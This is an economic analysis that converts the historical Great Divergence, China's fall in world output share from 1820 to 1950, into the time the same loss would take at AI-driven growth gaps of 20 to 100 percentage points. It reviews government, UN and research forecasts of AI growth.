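# How fast the Great Divergence would run at AI-era growth rates

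## What the Great Divergence was and why it is compared with AI

The Great Divergence is the period when Western Europe and North America industrialized and pulled far ahead of Asia. Between 1820 and 1950, China's share of world output fell from about 33% to 4.5% because the rest of the world grew about 1.8 percentage points a year faster than China. If AI created a growth gap of 20 percentage points a year, the same fall in share would take about twelve years. With a gap of 100 points, it would take a little over two years.

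### The episode and its dates

Kenneth Pomeranz coined the term "Great Divergence" in a 2000 book for the gap in productivity and living standards that opened between Europe and Asia. Historians disagree about when it opened. The older view is that Europe had been pulling ahead since 1500, perhaps since 1300. Pomeranz and other historians of the "California School" argued that the Yangzi Delta, the richest region of China, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) puts the start at around 1700, based on newer estimates of output per person that economic historians have pieced together from tax returns, farm accounts, parish registers and local gazetteers. In these estimates, the Delta stayed roughly level with north-west Europe until then, but went into a long decline while Britain kept growing. Pomeranz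 has since endorsed an eighteenth-century date.

People who call the divergence a 150-year event are counting roughly from 1800 to 1950. The usual figures, from the economic historian Angus Maddison, start in 1820 because evidence is scarcer before then. Maddison also estimated figures for earlier centuries in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, but warned that they rest on weaker documents and more conjecture. The end date is less arbitrary. By 1950 colonial rule had ended in most of Asia, and China's share of world GDP stopped falling. It stood at 4.6% in 1973 and 12.3% in 2001. India's share fell a little further, to 3.1% in 1973, before it recovered.

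China's share of world output rose during the eighteenth century even as incomes in the Delta slipped behind Britain's. The share grew from 22.3% in 1700 to 32.9% in 1820 because China's population nearly tripled, from 138 million to 381 million. The 1820 share is the highest for China in two thousand years of Maddison's estimates, so measuring the decline from that year gives the largest possible fall.

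### Who lost share and who gained it

Maddison gives these percentages of world output, at constant prices:

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| India | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Western Europe | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| United States | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 |

These figures are all reconstructions. Only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War, and Maddison gives China the same round $600 of income per person in 1300, 1500 and 1820. The broad result holds even if the errors are fairly large. If China's true share in 1820 was 28% instead of 33%, the growth gap behind the fall in its share shrinks from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.6.

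China's total output barely changed between 1820 and 1950, rising from about $229 billion to $240 billion in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, while output in the rest of the world grew nearly elevenfold. India's output doubled, but its share of world output still fell by about three quarters. Part of that fall is due to a change of borders, because the figures for India leave out Pakistan and Bangladesh from 1950 onwards, as Maddison notes in *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*.

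The gains went mostly to the United States. Western Europe produced a third of world output in 1870 and 1913, but by 1950 its share was only three points higher than in 1820. Maddison attributes the leading economies' faster growth to large increases in capital, schooling and trade. American machinery and equipment per head, for example, rose from $87 in 1820 to $6,110 in 1950. Most of Asia had no comparable build-up until after the Second World War. The exception was Japan, the one Asian country with an early strategy for catching up. Its share of world output was 3.0% in both 1820 and 1950.

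### Shares, growth rates and compounding

A party's share is its output divided by the total output of all parties. A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The difference between two growth rates is measured in percentage points, so an economy growing at 3% a year grows two percentage points faster than one growing at 1%.

If two economies each produce 100 units, each has a 50% share of their combined output. If one, the leader, then grows at 3% a year and the other, the laggard, at 1%, the growth gap is two percentage points. After one year, the leader produces about 103 units and the laggard about 101, so the laggard's share has fallen only to 49.5%. But growth compounds, meaning that each year's growth builds on the previous year's output. After 35 years, the leader produces 286 units and the laggard 142. The laggard's share has fallen to a third, although it produces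 42% more than it did at the start. After another 35 years, its share is a fifth.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the laggard's output divided by everyone else's. The odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 2 after 35 years and 1 to 4 after 70. How fast the odds halve depends only on the gap between the growth rates, so rates of 53% and 51% would halve them in 35 years, just as 3% and 1% do. With a gap of 20 percentage points, the odds halve in three and a half years.

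These rates compound continuously, so growth builds on itself throughout the year, not just at the end. This makes almost no difference at 3% a year but a large one at 100%, where output multiplies by about 2.7 in a year, while compounding once a year would only double it.

### The comparison with AI

In January 2026, the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether an AI revolution as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would lead to a second Great Divergence. The Council doesn't answer directly, because AI's future effects are uncertain. It reports what can be measured today, mostly which countries lead in AI. American companies drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, though the Council also cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending on AI in 2025.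 The American lead in model quality is smaller. Microsoft found that seven countries had a model among the top 200, and estimated that Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the United States.

The Council of Economic Advisers also collects forecasts of how much AI will add to GDP, and most fall between 1% and 45%, typically over ten years. These are one-off rises in the level of output, so even the highest adds less than four percentage points a year to growth over the decade. The exception is a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The Council reports Hanson's figure but treats artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every intellectual task humans can, as outside its scope, which sets aside the only case in the collection that could open a gap of 20 points or more.

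The same document offers one present-day growth gap as evidence about AI. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, against 1.1% for the G7 group of rich economies. This is weak evidence because the two groups overlap (the United States and Japan belong to both) and the partnership includes Gulf states whose growth has other sources. The European Union's share of world output is more telling. The Council of Economic Advisers puts it at 27% in 1980 and 14% in 2025. By the arithmetic above, that is a growth gap of about 1.8 percentage points a year, the same as China's between 1820 and 1950. A gap of this size can evidently last for decades without people in the losing region feeling that anything dramatic is happening.

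The Council's comparison reappears almost word for word in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had made its own comparison a month before the Council, in its December 2025 report *The Next Great Divergence*. UNDP writes about a danger to poor countries, whereas the Council writes about a race that America should win. In the report, the title refers to a potential period of rising inequality between countries. The presentation that launched the report, also called *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), describes a long divergence, then a convergence that reached only some countries, and now the arrival of AI in a world that is already very unequal. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, expects the forces that drive countries apart to dominate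 unless governments act.

UNDP's argument rests on two gaps. The capability gap is the difference in what countries can do with AI, given their electricity, internet access, computing power and skills. According to UNDP, two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. The vulnerability gap is the difference in how well countries can absorb the damage from AI. A rich country that loses clerical or call-centre jobs can pay to retrain the workers, but a poorer one may not have the money. UNDP insists that the outcome is not inevitable.

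UNDP's January 2026 article *The Next Great Divergence* simplifies the history a little too much when it describes "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800. On Maddison's figures, Western Europe's income per person was already twice China's in 1820, and Broadberry and Zhai's dating also implies that a gap had been opening for a century. The gap widened fastest later, so the error only slightly weakens the argument about AI.

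UNDP's press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If some countries got all of this gain and others got none, their growth rates would differ by about two points. That is only slightly more than the 1.8 points that separated China from the rest of the world, so a second divergence would take nearly as long as the first.

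Neither the Council of Economic Advisers nor UNDP converts the historical timescale into AI-era years. The Council says only that many measures of AI double every few months. Such measures, like the computing power used to train a model, can grow very fast for years without GDP doing the same. UNDP offers no conversion in its launch slides, press release or own summaries of the report.

### Firms, owners and gradual disempowerment

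The same arithmetic applies to any parties whose output or wealth adds up to a total, including firms, and some firms already outgrow others by 100 points a year. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were each more than tripling their AI revenue at an annual rate, according to figures cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, while earnings at S&P 500 companies grew by 10.3%. That is a gap of roughly 100 points a year with continuous compounding, though this is a loose measure because it compares revenue with earnings. Google and Uber grew at similar speeds when they were young, but such growth seldom lasts, and Amazon sustained it for only two years.

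Among owners of capital, different spending habits alone can produce the gap. Suppose two people have equal fortunes and both earn 25% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends four fifths of the income and reinvests the rest, so the second fortune grows by 5% a year. The growth gap is 20 points. After twelve years, the spender's share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about a twelfth, even though the spender has grown richer throughout.

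The case of the two owners bears on the debate about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state step by step, without any machine revolt, as AI takes over the work that once made them necessary. Much writing on AI risk asks whether AI systems will do what their owners want. This case shows that obedient AI does not protect against one form of gradual disempowerment. Even if both owners' systems follow every instruction exactly, the owner who chose consumption still loses most of what was an equal say.

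How much that loss matters depends on whether influence follows absolute wealth or share. Absolute wealth determines how much food or medical care someone can buy, so a smaller share alone does no harm there. In a shareholders' meeting, however, someone with a twelfth of the votes loses every contested vote to the holder of the rest, no matter how valuable the shares have become. Share matters in much the same way in bidding for scarce land, and probably in military rivalry between states. The historical case offers some evidence that influence follows share, but it is not a clean test. China lost share while foreign powers were intruding on its affairs, but Maddison also thought that Chinese and Indian nationalists were right to see colonial policy as a major barrier to growth. Political weakness may therefore have caused some of the lost share, as well as resulting from it.

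## How long the same loss of share takes at growth gaps of 20 to 100 points

The ratio of China's output to the rest of the world's fell from about 1 to 2 in 1820 to about 1 to 21 in 1950. How long a fall of this size takes depends only on the growth gap.

### The log-odds rule

Call the laggard's output L and everyone else's output R, so the odds are L divided by R. The derivation uses the natural logarithm, written ln, which turns multiplication into addition. An economy that grows at a steady 3% a year, continuously compounded, adds 0.03 to the logarithm of its output every year, whatever its size. Dividing two numbers means subtracting their logarithms, so the logarithm of the odds is ln L − ln R. Each year it gains the laggard's growth rate and loses everyone else's. The net loss is the growth gap:

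ln(odds after t years) = ln(odds at the start) − growth gap × t

Here the gap is a decimal, so 20 points is 0.20. Under a constant gap, the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line. The total fall is the cumulative gap, and dividing it by the yearly fall gives the time:

time = cumulative gap ÷ growth gap

Halving the odds, for example, requires a cumulative gap of ln 2, or 0.69. At two points a year, that takes 35 years, as in the earlier example. If the gap varies, the rule still works with the average gap, because the cumulative gap is the sum of the yearly gaps.

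Economists use the same step for incomes. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note for the funder Coefficient Giving, compares two paths for one developing country. AI raises growth immediately on the first path and years later on the second. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes equals the first path's cumulative extra growth over the second, because the country's ordinary growth is the same on both paths and cancels out. In the note's central case, a growth boost of 16 percentage points a year and a delay of ten years leave a cumulative gap of 1.6, so income on the first path ends up 4.95 times income on the second and the ratio stays there.

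The calculation uses odds rather than shares because China is itself part of the world total, so comparing China with the world compares it partly with itself. Between 1820 and 1950, China's share fell by a factor of 7.3, while its odds fell by a factor of 10.4. Using the fall in share would wrongly cut the answer for a 20-point gap from 11.7 years to 9.9. The error matters for a country that produces a third of world output, but hardly at all for one that produces 1%.

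### The historical growth gap

The inputs for the rule come from the GDP table in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. From 1820 to 1950, China's output grew 1.05-fold and the rest of the world's grew 10.9-fold, so the rest of the world grew 10.4-fold relative to China. The natural logarithm of 10.4 is 2.34, which is China's cumulative gap. Over 130 years, that averages 1.8 percentage points a year.

An average can hide a lot, so it is worth checking the periods in between. These growth rates are in percent a year, continuously compounded:

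| | China | Rest of the world | Growth gap (points) | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | −0.37 | 1.36 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.56 | 2.31 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 1913–1950 | −0.02 | 1.93 | 1.95 | 0.72 |
| 1820–1950 | 0.04 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 2.34 |

The growth gap was nearly steady, so a constant gap describes the real episode fairly well. The steadiness looks like a coincidence. In the first period, China's output shrank by a sixth while the rest of the world grew slowly. In the second, China grew again, but growth in the rest of the world rose by about as much. In the third, China stagnated while growth in the rest of the world slowed a little.

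China lost 15.8 percentage points of world output in the first fifty years and only 4.3 in the last 37, even though the growth gap was widest at the end. The yearly loss is roughly the growth gap times the share times one minus the share. For a given gap, the loss is therefore largest when the share is near a half, and a country with little share left loses little each year even if the gap is wide.

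About 70% of China's cumulative gap came from income per person, which fell in China and rose more than threefold elsewhere. The rest came from population, which grew 44% in China between 1820 and 1950 and tripled elsewhere. Growth has the same effect on an economy's share whether it comes from more workers or richer ones.

India's cumulative gap over the same 130 years was 1.48, or 1.1 points a year. The annual gap was much less steady than China's, rising from 0.6 points in 1820–1870 to 1.2 in 1870–1913 and 1.7 after that. The last figure is too high because of the change of borders. Together, China and India fell from 49% of world output to 9%, a cumulative gap of 2.31, almost exactly the same as China's alone.

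Even a disagreement by a factor of two about Chinese incomes changes the time at a 20-point gap by only three or four years. Pomeranz thought it likely that average incomes in China were comparable to Western Europe's even in the late eighteenth century, though Maddison found this unconvincing. If Pomeranz was right and this was still so in 1820, China would have produced half the world's output. The cumulative gap would then be 3.04, and the loss would take 15.2 years at 20 points instead of 11.7. The lower 1820 share of 28% considered earlier gives a cumulative gap of 2.11 and a time of 10.6 years. There is also some support for keeping Maddison's prices. In an OECD chapter on a later update of the estimates, Jutta Bolt tested several ways of projecting GDP back in time and concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark still gives the most plausible results.

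### The conversion

Dividing the cumulative gap of 2.34 by the annual growth gap gives the number of years the same loss of share takes. The table shows the number of years from China's 1820 share of 32.9% to each of its later shares. The first row shows the actual history.

| Growth gap (points) | Compression factor | To 17.1% (1870) | To 8.8% (1913) | To 4.5% (1950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 50 | 93 | 130 |
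| 20 | 11 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 28 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 56 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The compression factor is the new growth gap divided by the old one, which gives how many times faster the same loss of share happens. Suppose a country with a third of world output faced a 20-point growth gap from the start of 2027. Its share would fall to China's 1870 level in the spring of 2031, the 1913 level in early 2035, and the 1950 level in the autumn of 2038. It would lose more than four percentage points of world output in the first year and less than one in the last.

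India's smaller loss would take 7.4 years at a growth gap of 20 points, 3.0 years at 50 and 1.5 years at 100. The European Union's loss of share since 1980, a cumulative gap of 0.82, took 45 years and would take four at a growth gap of 20 points.

The table assumes that each growth gap opens at once and stays constant for the whole period. This assumption is strong at 20 points and stronger at 100, where the leader's output grows more than tenfold relative to the laggard's before the loss of share is complete.

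### Yearly growth rates

Most people who quote growth rates mean something slightly different from the continuous rates used so far. When a statistics office reports that an economy grew by 22%, it means that this year's output is 1.22 times last year's. The equivalent continuous rate is ln 1.22, or 19.9%. With yearly compounding China's historical gap is 1.82 points instead of 1.80, but at the growth rates considered here the choice can add a year or more to the answer:

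| Laggard's yearly growth | Leader's yearly growth | Leader's yearly gain on the laggard | Equivalent continuous gap (points) | Years for China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 19.6% | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 2% | 52% | 49.0% | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| 2% | 102% | 98.0% | 68.3 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 50% | 15.4% | 14.3 | 16.4 |

The last row has the same 20-point difference as the first, but the loss takes over three years longer because odds depend on the ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's. When the leader grows by 22% and the laggard by 2%, that ratio rises by 19.6% (1.22/1.02). With growth of 50% and 30%, it rises by only 15.4% (1.50/1.30). The same 20-point difference raises the ratio less when the laggard is growing faster. With growth of 100% and 80%, the loss would take 22 years.

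*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of leaders and laggards. If the whole world grew this fast, many laggards would probably be growing quickly too, and a 20-point difference between the headline yearly rates of leaders and laggards would then mean a growth gap of about 14 or 15 points.

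To use the rule with yearly figures, convert both growth rates to continuous ones first and then subtract.

### Whether the loss could take months

The Council of Economic Advisers wrote of doubling every few months only for measures of AI, not for shares of world output. But the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, in *White House AI Report* (2026), describes the speed of an AI divergence in months, summarizing the Council as finding that "what once took decades now unfolds in months".

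The stronger version, "decades" into "months", is a fair description of one halving of the odds at the very top of the range. At a growth gap of 100 points, a halving takes 8 months with continuous compounding, or 12 months if the laggard grows 2% a year and the leader 102%, compounded yearly. The same halving took China about 38 years on average. The description is wrong for China's whole loss, which needs 3.4 halvings in a row and takes 28 months on the first convention and 41 on the second. Both can be counted in months, but most people would call them two to three and a half years. It is also wrong for any halving at a gap of 20 points, which takes three and a half years.

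For the full loss to happen within one year, the leader's output must grow more than tenfold relative to the laggard's, doubling relative to it every three and a half months. If the laggard grows by 2%, the leader must grow by about 960%. The claim would be right if GDP grew like the measures in the Council's report. But those measures started from very small numbers, and a company can triple its spending on chips without first building three times as many factories, roads and power stations, while an economy of ordinary size would have to build all of that to grow as much.

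Tom Davidson gives an example on this timescale in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. An AI company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines and buildings. It has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion in the rest of the world before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion after nine months.

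The log-odds rule gives nearly the same result. Going from odds of 1 to 400 to even odds is a cumulative gap of 6.0, and doing so in nine months takes a growth gap of about 800 points a year, eight times the top of the 20-to-100 range. Davidson bets against such speed immediately after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimates that physical capital would then double about once a year. At that pace, with the rest of the world standing still, the company would need between eight and nine years to reach even odds. Davidson later came to see monthly doubling as more plausible than before, because the relevant AI is the far more capable kind that might exist after a burst of rapid improvement in software, but would still bet against it.

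### The leader's side

The rule also applies to the party that gains share. The leader's odds are the reciprocal of the laggard's, so the logarithm of the leader's odds rises in a straight line at the same rate as the laggard's falls.

A country with 25% of world output, roughly the current share of the United States at market exchange rates, has odds of 1 to 3. If it grows 20 points faster than everyone else, its odds triple every 5.5 years. They reach 1 to 1 after 5.5 years, 3 to 1 after 11 and 9 to 1 after 16.5, which means shares of 50%, 75% and 90%. Most of the gain comes in the first 11 years, which add 50 percentage points, compared with 15 in the next 5.5. The table gives the years needed to reach three levels from a starting share of 25%.

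| Growth gap (points) | To 50% | To 90% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

A cumulative gap as large as China's, 2.34, would take such a country from 25% to 78% of world output. No country produced more than a third of world output at any of the eleven dates in Maddison's estimates, which span two thousand years. The highest shares were India's in the year 1 and China's in 1820, both 32.9%, though the figure for India is largely conjecture.

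A leader that starts with a small share of world output takes longer to reach half. A country starting at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, needs 23 years at a 20-point gap. Starting at 2% instead saves only three and a half years, the time a 20-point gap takes to double the odds.

### "The rest of the world" is a mixture

All the numbers above are based on a single growth rate for the rest of the world. But that rate is an average of the countries' growth rates, weighted by their output. A country that grows faster than the others makes up more of the total output each year, so the average drifts towards the fastest country's rate even if no country speeds up.

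A laggard loses share more slowly when only one country takes off than when the whole rest of the world does. Suppose the laggard starts with China's 1820 share of 32.9%, the leader starts with 25%, and other countries, which grow as fast as the laggard, have the remaining 42.1%. The leader grows 20 points faster than all of them. At first the leader produces only 37% of the output outside the laggard, so the rest of the world as a whole grows 7.5 points faster than the laggard. That gap widens to 12.3 points after five years and 16.3 after ten. After 16.3 years, the laggard's share has fallen to 4.5%, the leader produces 90% of world output, and the other countries' share has fallen from 42% to 6%, the same proportional loss as the laggard's. If the whole rest of the world grew 20 points faster than the laggard, its share would fall to 4.5% in 11.7 years.

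If the United States grows 20 points faster than China, how fast China loses share of world output depends on how many other countries grow at the American rate. If most of them do, the conversion table applies as it stands. If none do, the loss takes several years longer, but many more countries lose share alongside China.

In the historical case, the rest of the world was also a mixture of economies growing at different rates. The United States, the fastest-growing large economy, made up less than 3% of the output outside China in 1820 and 29% in 1950. On Maddison's figures it grew by 4.2% a year from 1820 to 1870, by 3.9% until 1913 and by 2.8% until 1950. Its rising share of output raised average growth outside China, while its own slowdown limited the increase. This is partly why the growth gap between China and the rest of the world stayed so steady.

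The historical benchmark also depends on the choice of partner. China's growth gap with the United States alone was 3.6 points a year, twice its gap with the world outside China. Its gap with Western Europe was 1.6 points. A future gap of 20 points between two particular countries should be compared with the 3.6 points between China and the United States, which gives a compression factor between 5 and 6 instead of 11. China's output fell from eighteen times America's in 1820 to about a sixth of it in 1950. Even with the smaller compression factor, that 130-year fall would take less than 24 years.

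### Britain's eightfold rise

Davidson judges how far a leader in AI might rise by comparing it with Britain. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold "during the industrial revolution", and a similar rise during the AI transition would bring the United States' share to about 70%.

Multiplying 25% by eight gives 200%, so the eightfold rise cannot apply to the share. A footnote in the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the actual calculation, which multiplies the odds. America's odds of 1 to 3 become 8 to 3, or 72%. This is the right way to carry a relative gain over to a country with a larger starting share, and it is the log-odds rule in another form. (Britain's odds rose slightly more than its share, by a factor of 8.6, but that would only raise the result to 74%.)

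The dates are a bigger problem. Another footnote there dates the eightfold rise to 1500–1900, from 1% to 8% of world GDP. Few historians would call those four centuries the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, treats it as falling within 1700–1870, when British income per person grew by 0.48% a year. Maddison has Britain at 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.0% in 1870, so more than a third of the eightfold rise is a matter of the two centuries before 1700. More precisely, the rise from 1.1% to 2.9% makes up 44% of the cumulative gap between 1500 and 1870. It matters a great deal which starting date one picks:

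| Country and period | Share of world output | Odds multiplied by | Same factor applied to a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1500–1870 | 1.1% to 9.0% | 8.6 | 74% |
| Britain, 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3 | 53% |
| Britain, 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8 | 37% |
| United States, 1820–1950 | 1.8% to 27.3% | 20 | 87% |

With Broadberry's dates for the Industrial Revolution, the comparison gives the United States 53% of world output, not 70%. This matters because half of world output is a threshold in Davidson's argument. If larger trading blocs grow faster than smaller ones, a country with more than half can outgrow the rest of the world even without their trade, while a country with less can fall behind if the others trade among themselves. At 53% the United States is barely over the threshold, and a small change in the data would put it below. Maddison put the American share at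 21.4% in 2001 after adjusting for price differences between countries, and from that starting point the 1700–1870 factor gives only 48%. For China, which Davidson starts at 20%, the result falls from two thirds to 45%.

The correction does not rule out one country producing more than half of world output. The United States, in the last row of the table, is a stronger precedent than Britain, though Davidson does not use it. Between 1820 and 1950 it multiplied its odds by 20, with a growth gap of 2.3 points a year. But both countries started small, and both grew partly by adding people. The American population rose fifteenfold, and faster population growth accounts for nearly half of Britain's gain on the rest of the world after 1700. A country that already produces a quarter of world output has much less room to grow by drawing in people and resources from elsewhere. The correction also does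 not affect Davidson's case for a coalition, because by his count the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output.

Between 1700 and 1870, Britain grew only 0.7 points a year faster than the rest of the world, less than half the gap that later shrank China's share. With a 20-point gap, Britain's gain over those 170 years would take six years, and the full eightfold rise in the odds would take a little over ten.

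## Where a growth gap of tens of points could come from

A growth gap of 20 percentage points requires the leader to grow by at least 20% a year, unless the laggards are shrinking. It also requires the laggards to fall behind. How fast the leader can grow depends mainly on how much human work machines can take over. Whether the laggards keep up depends on their access to the machines and on how much of their income they spend on building more.

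### Growth when machines can do every task

Investment alone cannot sustain fast growth today because machines need people to work with. A haulage company that doubles its trucks without hiring drivers will deliver little more than before. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means productive things that people can make more of, such as machines, buildings and computers. If machines could do every task, including building and running other machines, this bottleneck would disappear. Twice the capital would produce twice the output, and growth would follow a simple rule:

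growth rate = reinvestment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The reinvestment rate is the fraction of output that people turn into new capital instead of consuming it. Depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Korinek and Suh (2024) give a numerical example of this case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Each year, $100 of capital produces $50 of output, and people reinvest 56% of that, or $28. Since $10 of the old capital wears out, the stock grows by $18, or 18%. Growth settles at this rate whether machines take five years or twenty to learn every task. In their comparison case, where machines take over only 1% of the tasks humans still do each year, growth stays at about 2%.

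Much of the 18% growth comes from the 56% reinvestment rate, which Korinek and Suh derive by modelling a household that weighs consumption now against consumption later. The household reinvests so much because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. If people reinvested 25% instead, the same fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5% a year. Latham-Proença adopts the 18% as a benchmark but warns that it is not an empirical estimate, because nobody has a credible figure for how much an economy of robots, data centres, power stations and mines would produce per unit of capital.

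### Partial automation

Latham-Proença also estimates growth if machines take over only some of the work that people still do. The estimates lie on a curve from 2% growth with no further automation to 18% with full automation. Each additional tenth of these tasks that machines take over multiplies growth before depreciation by 1.13. Growth reaches 7.7% if machines take over 50% of the tasks and 12.1% if they take over 75%.

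If the laggard keeps growing by 2%, China's loss of share would take 23 years in the first case and 41 in the second. Even full automation gives a gap of only 16 points on this calibration, so the loss would take almost 15 years. The shape of the curve is approximate, and growth at the rates for partial automation might not last, because any task that still needs people brings back diminishing returns.

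Growth can also be higher for a few years while automation raises output to a new level. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth then reaches 15% a year, even though the model leaves out advances in robotics, and GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The paper attaches no probability to this scenario. A country that missed the whole boost would have a cumulative gap of 0.28, about an eighth of China's.

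### Estimates of 30% a year and more

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the case for growth of 30% a year. One argument is that AI could do both research and ordinary work, so a bigger economy would produce more ideas, which would make it bigger still. Growth would then accelerate, a possibility that a later section covers. A simpler argument doesn't depend on new ideas. It treats AI systems as workers that a company can build, and starts from the cost of a worker.

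Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 at the computer prices they used. An economy that could build workers this cheaply would grow by more than 30% a year if it reinvested about 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done. The weak point is the estimate of how much computation it takes to match a brain. If it takes ten times as much, a worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces to grow by more than 30% a year. Falling hardware prices would gradually ease this problem. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

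Their remaining argument concerns a burst of growth like the one in the Anthropic scenario. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free and people moved to the other 10%, output could rise a hundredfold, under middling assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another. Even over 17 years, that would be growth of more than 30% a year. If people still did 25% of tasks and substitution were harder, output would rise only eightfold, and it would have to do so within eight years to reach the same rate. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

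*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 30% a year by 2035, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). But the simulation assumes that a planner invests whatever amount is best for people over their lifetimes. For 2025 that amount was about $25 trillion, more than three quarters of US GDP, and actual investment was far lower. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

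The highest estimates are based on how quickly factories could produce more factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses official US data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it needs. It assumes that robots and computers do all the work, using today's production methods, and that all output goes into expansion. After accounting for the cost of robots, more expensive raw materials and energy, and construction delays, it estimates that such an economy would grow by 59% to 95% a year, depending on how many hours a day its factories run. Davidson's estimate that physical capital could double in about a year, a rate of 69%, lies within this range. If people consume part of the output, the range falls to 32% to 57%.

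These figures describe an economy in which machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this shift would take several years. Robot production is growing more slowly for now. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output across robot types grows by an average of 23% a year, doubling about every three years, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open.

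### Why most economists expect much less

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is near the bottom of the range. As Cunningham summarizes it, AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs would fall by about a quarter on each automated task, which would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the OECD expects AI to add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the G7 countries, depending mostly on how fast companies adopt it.

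In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between high and low forecasts to different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Most economists consider only recent models, while AI researchers anticipate AGI. This explanation fits Acemoglu's method well. If it were the whole explanation, economists told to assume very capable AI would forecast very fast growth.

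*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters, run between October 2025 and February 2026, about American economic growth. The median forecast was 2.5% a year. For a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as a human worker, the median economist forecast 3.5% growth in 2050. The median AI expert forecast 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

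The scenario falls short of full automation, and respondents knew regulation or slow adoption could delay the use of the technology, but the difference is still very large. On Latham-Proença's curve, growth of 3.5% corresponds to machines taking over only about 16% of the tasks that people still do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists' 80% range for growth in this scenario ran from 1% to 7%, and 7% corresponds to about 45% of tasks. Either most of these economists expect companies to leave capable AI largely unused for decades, or they think growth would be far below 18% even if companies used it fully. Their written reasons include both slow adoption and shortages of energy, chips and factories.

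The table converts the forecasts into growth gaps, assuming that the laggard grows by 2% a year and gets nothing from AI.

| Forecast or estimate | Growth gap (points) | Years for China's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.07 | over 3,000 |
| OECD, fast adoption | 1.3 | 180 |
| Surveyed economists, very capable AI | 1.5 | 160 |
| Full automation, 56% reinvested | 16 | 15 |
| Simulation with optimal investment | 24 | 10 |
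| Self-expanding industry, some consumption | 30–55 | 4–8 |
| Self-expanding industry, no consumption | 57–93 | 2.5–4 |

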